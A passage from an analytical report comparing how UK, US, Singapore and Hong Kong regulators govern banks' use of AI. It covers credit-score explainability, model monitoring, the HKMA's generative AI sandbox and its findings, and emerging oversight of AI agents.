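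The score is also hard to explain. Banks commonly use tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's result. The PRA warns in its slides that these tools assume the inputs are unrelated to one another, which is rarely true. Applicants with high incomes, for example, also tend to pay more rent. When the PRA compared rankings from several tools and types of model, a variable that belonged in 35th place sometimes came second. It concluded that the tools are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter. If a bank relied on such a tool for its reasons for refusal, an American applicant could receive a clear, specific but wrong explanation, and spend a year paying down a debt that had little to do with the decision. The bank should therefore test whether changing the stated factor changes the score. For some products it may do better with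 a simpler model, which the PRA suggests can be more appropriate when machine learning is only slightly more accurate.

How often the bank should monitor the score depends on whether the score changes by itself. The PRA told firms that checking every six months may not be often enough for a model that recalibrates automatically. If the vendor updated the score monthly, six small changes could build up before anyone at the bank checked their combined effect. The PRA also suggested keeping an approved fallback model ready in case performance collapses. Under SR 26-2, the frequency isn't fixed and depends on the model, the available data and materiality.

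### Is AI risk more than model risk?

MAS started from model risk management in its 2024 recommendations, then widened its expectations in later guidelines. The main reason to go further is that model rules mostly concern harm to the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which is narrower than the "adverse consequences" in the 2011 guidance. If the credit score led the bank to wrongly refuse most applicants who had recently moved to the country, a validator looking for financial losses would find almost nothing wrong, whereas MAS's impact factor directly includes harm to those applicants.

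SS1/23 falls between the two. The PRA lists breaches of law and damage to a bank's reputation among the consequences of model risk, and it tells developers to look for bias. A bank following SS1/23 therefore has reason to care about discrimination, but largely because discrimination could harm the bank.

A fair comparison with the MAS Guidelines needs more than SS1/23, because MAS supervises both the soundness of firms and their treatment of customers. In the UK, the PRA supervises soundness and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the treatment of customers, including through its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. The bank's UK subsidiary has to satisfy both regulators. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI.

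In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) for a wait-and-see approach that it thought could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The FCA then reviewed the use of AI in retail finance, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). The committee's concern about consumers was reasonable, because SS1/23 gives banks detailed expectations for validating a credit score, but they have to work out for themselves what good outcomes mean for the people the score rejects.

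Reliance on outside suppliers is the other difficulty. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17%, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Uhlig reported in *Financial services firms rush to AI despite lack of understanding* that many firms were also highly uncertain about how the technology worked. The regulators have since published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), so the 2024 figures are no longer the latest.

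Model rules work well for a purchased credit score, because the bank uses the score to make decisions. They are a poor fit when a call-centre contractor uses AI to choose which complaints to pass on to the bank, because the bank might never see the system's output or know that the system exists. MAS's final text covers such systems. In the UK, the bank would have to rely on the PRA's separate outsourcing expectations, which make the bank's board responsible for the contractor's work but were not written for AI.

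Banks mostly like the UK's approach. At three meetings in late 2025, several firms called SS1/23 pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to the Bank of England (2026), though firms have an obvious interest in avoiding more rules. Their comments on validation are more telling because they count against the framework the firms were praising. Several said their traditional validation methods would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because those methods depend on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing and limiting what whole systems do.

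Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told ministers in April that the Bank would build on SS1/23 during the year. They were also keeping under review whether AI needed further "guardrails". A modest addition would solve most of the problem with the credit score. The PRA could ask banks to raise a model's tier when its errors would seriously harm customers, even if those errors would cost the bank little. The chatbot needs different tests, because a bank cannot check a conversation against a repayment record.

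## Hong Kong: guidance and supervised testing for generative AI

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises Hong Kong's banks and acts as its central bank, has run a sandbox since 2024 to find suitable tests for chatbots. In a sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision before wide release. The HKMA gives banks broad principles, watches them try the technology and uses what it learns to write more detailed guidance.

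The HKMA's *Keynote Speech at ALB Hong Kong Regulatory and Compliance Summit 2026* (2026) explains this approach by arguing that finance is about managing risk while innovation is about failing fast, so a regulator that wants both has to be "interactive and iterative". This is a good argument when a technology is new. A regulator that has watched ten banks try to stop chatbots from inventing answers has some idea which controls work and what they cost. Without that experience, it might demand something impossible, such as a full account of why a language model chose each word, or accept something useless, such as a disclaimer.

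### The principles of 2019 and 2024

The HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its general guidance on AI, predates today's chatbots. It sets out 12 principles for banks to apply in proportion to risk. They cover all AI, including the example bank's credit score. The bank should test the score rigorously before using it, preferably with an independent party involved, and check the vendor against the same principles. It should also be able to suspend the score quickly and return to its old process. The HKMA rules out any "black-box excuse", so the bank cannot respond to questions about a refusal by saying that nobody understands the model.

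Four days later, the HKMA issued a second circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), which asks banks to let customers request a review of an AI decision and, where appropriate, to explain which data and factors affected it. A refused borrower in Hong Kong should therefore get much the same explanation as one in the EU, but under supervisory guidance, not as a legal right. In March 2026, the HKMA added principles on alternative data in *Consumer Protection in the Use of Alternative Data* (2026). These would matter if the vendor's score used information such as phone bills or shopping records.

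The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the 2019 consumer principles to generative AI that customers deal with directly. It adds expectations in four areas:

- On governance and accountability, the board and senior management answer for everything the AI decides. The bank should define where it will use the AI, validate the model and, in the early stage, keep a person in control of whether its output is accurate.
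- On fairness, the output should not put any group of customers at an unfair disadvantage. In the early stage, customers should be able to opt out or ask for a person to step in, as far as practicable. If the bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should offer a review.
- On transparency and disclosure, the bank should tell customers that it uses generative AI, what for, and what the limitations are.
- On data privacy and protection, the bank should safeguard customer data, comply with privacy law and take account of the privacy commissioner's guidance on AI.

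### Applying the circular to the chatbot

The example bank would first decide that its chatbot may discuss fees, opening hours and the steps of a loan application, but not whether a customer should borrow. An appropriate committee would consider how wrong answers could harm customers. The bank would tell customers in the opening message that they are talking to an AI system that can make mistakes, and would give them a button to reach an employee.

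Human control is harder to arrange, because requiring an employee to approve every answer would make the chatbot slow and labour-intensive. The bank could start by having the chatbot draft replies for call-centre staff to correct and send. After a few months, the bank would know how often staff corrected each type of answer, and it could let the chatbot reply directly on subjects where corrections were rare.

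The HKMA does not define when the "early stage" ends. A bank that wants to cut costs will be tempted to end it quickly, and customers could lose both the human check and the opt-out at once. It would be better to tie the end of the stage to evidence, such as a measured error rate for each subject.

### How the sandbox works

The HKMA and Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, launched the sandbox in August 2024 for banks only. In March 2026 the HKMA and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions opened an expanded version, Sandbox++, to insurers, insurance brokers, securities firms, pension trustees and intermediaries, and e-wallet companies. The HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) describes the process:

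1. A regulated firm applies, with or without a technology partner, and submits its design, its models and a risk assessment. A vendor cannot apply alone.
2. The regulators select projects for their novelty, complexity, value to the industry and fair use of the computing power.
3. Cyberport supplies free computing power and technical support, and the regulators give feedback.
4. The firm runs its trial in a secure environment at Cyberport, using public, anonymised or synthetic data where appropriate. Each project should include safety measures such as bias detection and monitoring of the AI's output.
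5. The firm submits a final report to its regulator. The whole process usually takes six to eight months from selection.

Admission does not mean the regulator endorses the product, and a firm that wants to launch it afterwards must still follow its normal procedures for new technology.

The sandbox has grown quickly, as the HKMA (2025) announcement of the second cohort and the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* show.

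| Cohort | Announced | Proposals | Use cases selected | Firms | Technology partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2024 | Over 40 | 15 | 10 banks | 4 |
| Second | October 2025 | Over 60 | 27 | 20 banks | 14 |
| First of Sandbox++ | August 2026 | Nearly 100 | 36 | 30 financial institutions | 27 |

### What the first banks found

The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) reports on the first cohort. Much of it concerns generative AI's tendency to make things up. Banks instructed their models to answer only from supplied documents and to indicate when the documents did not contain the answer. They also reduced the randomness of the output. Their chatbots searched the bank's documents before answering and cited the paragraph they relied on. The HKMA calls careful instructions "a mitigation, not a guarantee", and the banks got the best results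 by combining methods.

One bank found that training a model on details such as product names made it less accurate. The bank instead had the model write placeholders and filled them in from a live database. The example bank could do the same with fees and interest rates, which change too often for a model to memorise.

Another bank tested its chatbot for bias in a way that others could easily copy. It asked the chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one characteristic, such as the customer's age or nationality. It then masked that characteristic in the answers and compared their content, clarity and tone, assessing more than 500 results. A filter described in the same report is less convincing. To avoid assumptions about age, it would rewrite a question about "an elderly retiree" to ask about someone with a low tolerance for risk and a fixed income. This rewrite itself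 stereotypes retirees, many of whom are comfortable with risk.

Banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30% to 80%, and users rated 86% of the AI's outputs favourably. In one trial, a bank trained a model on 1,000 examples of such reports, and two measures of how closely its text resembled experts' reports rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures don't measure how often the AI was wrong, because a report that names the wrong account can closely resemble a correct one, and a user may like an answer without knowing that it is false.

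The cohort also tested AI for lending. One bank had a model assess loans to small businesses and write out its reasoning so that loan officers could check each step. The written steps help an officer catch a wrong revenue figure, but they may not show how the model reached its conclusion. The PRA found a similar problem with tools for explaining credit scores.

### What a sandbox cannot show

Trials like these can show that a technique is workable and what tends to go wrong while a bank is building a tool. They provide much less evidence of how often the finished tool will fail. The banks volunteered, and they knew that their supervisor would read the results. The HKMA accepted fewer than half of the proposals, preferring novel and complex ones. A鈥simple chatbot that explains fees might be too ordinary to be selected, although many customers will encounter that kind first.

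A test can also be too small to rule out many serious mistakes after launch. If a chatbot makes none in 500 test conversations, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the usual 95% confidence limit), even if those conversations were a random sample of real ones. At 100,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to about 600 serious mistakes. The regulators describe the sandbox as a place for early validation rather than "production-grade deployment", so the example bank would need to keep sampling and checking conversations after launch.

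The HKMA also has an interest in good results, because it promotes generative AI as well as supervising its use. It ends its report by calling the technology a "strategic imperative" for banks. The findings may still be right, but a regulator that has urged banks to adopt a technology may be slow to conclude that it isn't ready. Publishing a list of the projects that banks abandoned, and why, would make the reported successes easier to believe.

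### Include, exclude or test first?

The HKMA issued its consumer circular on generative AI six days after launching the sandbox and four months before naming the first participants, so Hong Kong did not strictly test first and write rules later. The HKMA applied its existing principles to generative AI immediately and left the technical details to be worked out in the trials.

The five jurisdictions treat the chatbot, and any AI agent the bank might build from it, as follows.

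| | Generative AI chatbot | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The MAS Guidelines cover it | The guidelines cover them; MAS plans to consult on them in 2027 |
| Hong Kong | The 2019 principles and the 2024 circular cover it | The 2019 principles apply; trials and a discussion paper are under way |
| EU | Customers must know they are dealing with AI, and the high-risk duties apply if it takes part in credit assessment | No separate category; duties depend on what the agent is for |
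| UK | The Consumer Duty covers its effects on customers, and SS1/23 applies if it counts as a model | The same rules; the Bank of England is considering whether AI needs more |
| US | SR 26-2 excludes it and leaves controls to the bank | Excluded in the same way |

Including generative AI in general guidance is better than excluding it, because a bank can list its chatbot, put someone in charge of it and rate the harm it could do before anyone has agreed on the best way to test it. The American agencies could have kept these basic steps for chatbots. Guidance that includes generative AI can still take effect slowly, though. MAS gives firms until October 2028 to put its life cycle controls in place, whereas the HKMA's circular has applied to customer chatbots since August 2024, with no transition period.

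Agents make the choice harder because their mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's. A chatbot can correct a misstated fee in its next message, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment that an agent sends to the wrong account. More than 60% of the second cohort's use cases explored agents (卢, 2026, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*). In the UK, NatWest, Starling and Lloyds are talking to the FCA as they prepare to try agents with retail customers, according to a Reuters report cited by Fintech News Hong Kong.

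The HKMA has responded with principles, research and more trials. In October 2026 it published a framework for bank AI based on accountability, resilience and trust (Compliance Week, *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI*, 2026). On 2 November it launched Project SAGE, which studies agents in shopping, corporate treasury and payments between machines, along with safeguards for the agents' identity and authority (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance*, 2026). The HKMA has also asked for comments on a discussion paper about how banks should govern agents. One response, Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, proposes a practical test of whether customers can challenge an agent's decision, using a hypothetical loan application. The test usefully supplements the 2019 right to request a review,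 because a reviewer can do little if the agent left no record of its steps.

MAS is working on the same problems. In July 2026 it published a white paper on checking agents' actions before execution. If the example bank let its chatbot pay bills, such a check could compare each payment with the customer's instructions and stop it if they differed. Later monitoring might find the mistake only after the money had gone. In November MAS announced a plan for a protocol to identify agents. Banks will need something like this when customers start using their own agents to request transfers, because a bank has to know whose agent it is dealing with.

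Waiting for trials means that the evidence arrives late. The HKMA selected its first cohort in December 2024 and published the findings in October 2025, as it announced a second cohort that would mostly explore agents. If the agent trials it selected in August 2026 take as long, their findings will appear around mid-2027, and MAS could still use them in its consultation that year. Until then, banks should limit agents to small payments and reversible actions.

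Banks can be held responsible for an agent's mistakes before any trial takes place. An HKMA enforcement official said it would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure of internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). The industry seems content to accept firm responsibility while guidance develops gradually. ASIFMA has praised Hong Kong's approach, and Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, though smaller banks could struggle with model governance. A small bank that buys an agent from a vendor may have nobody able to design a proper test. The HKMA could help by turning the sandbox's best tests, such as the paired questions for bias, into a standard set that any bank can run.
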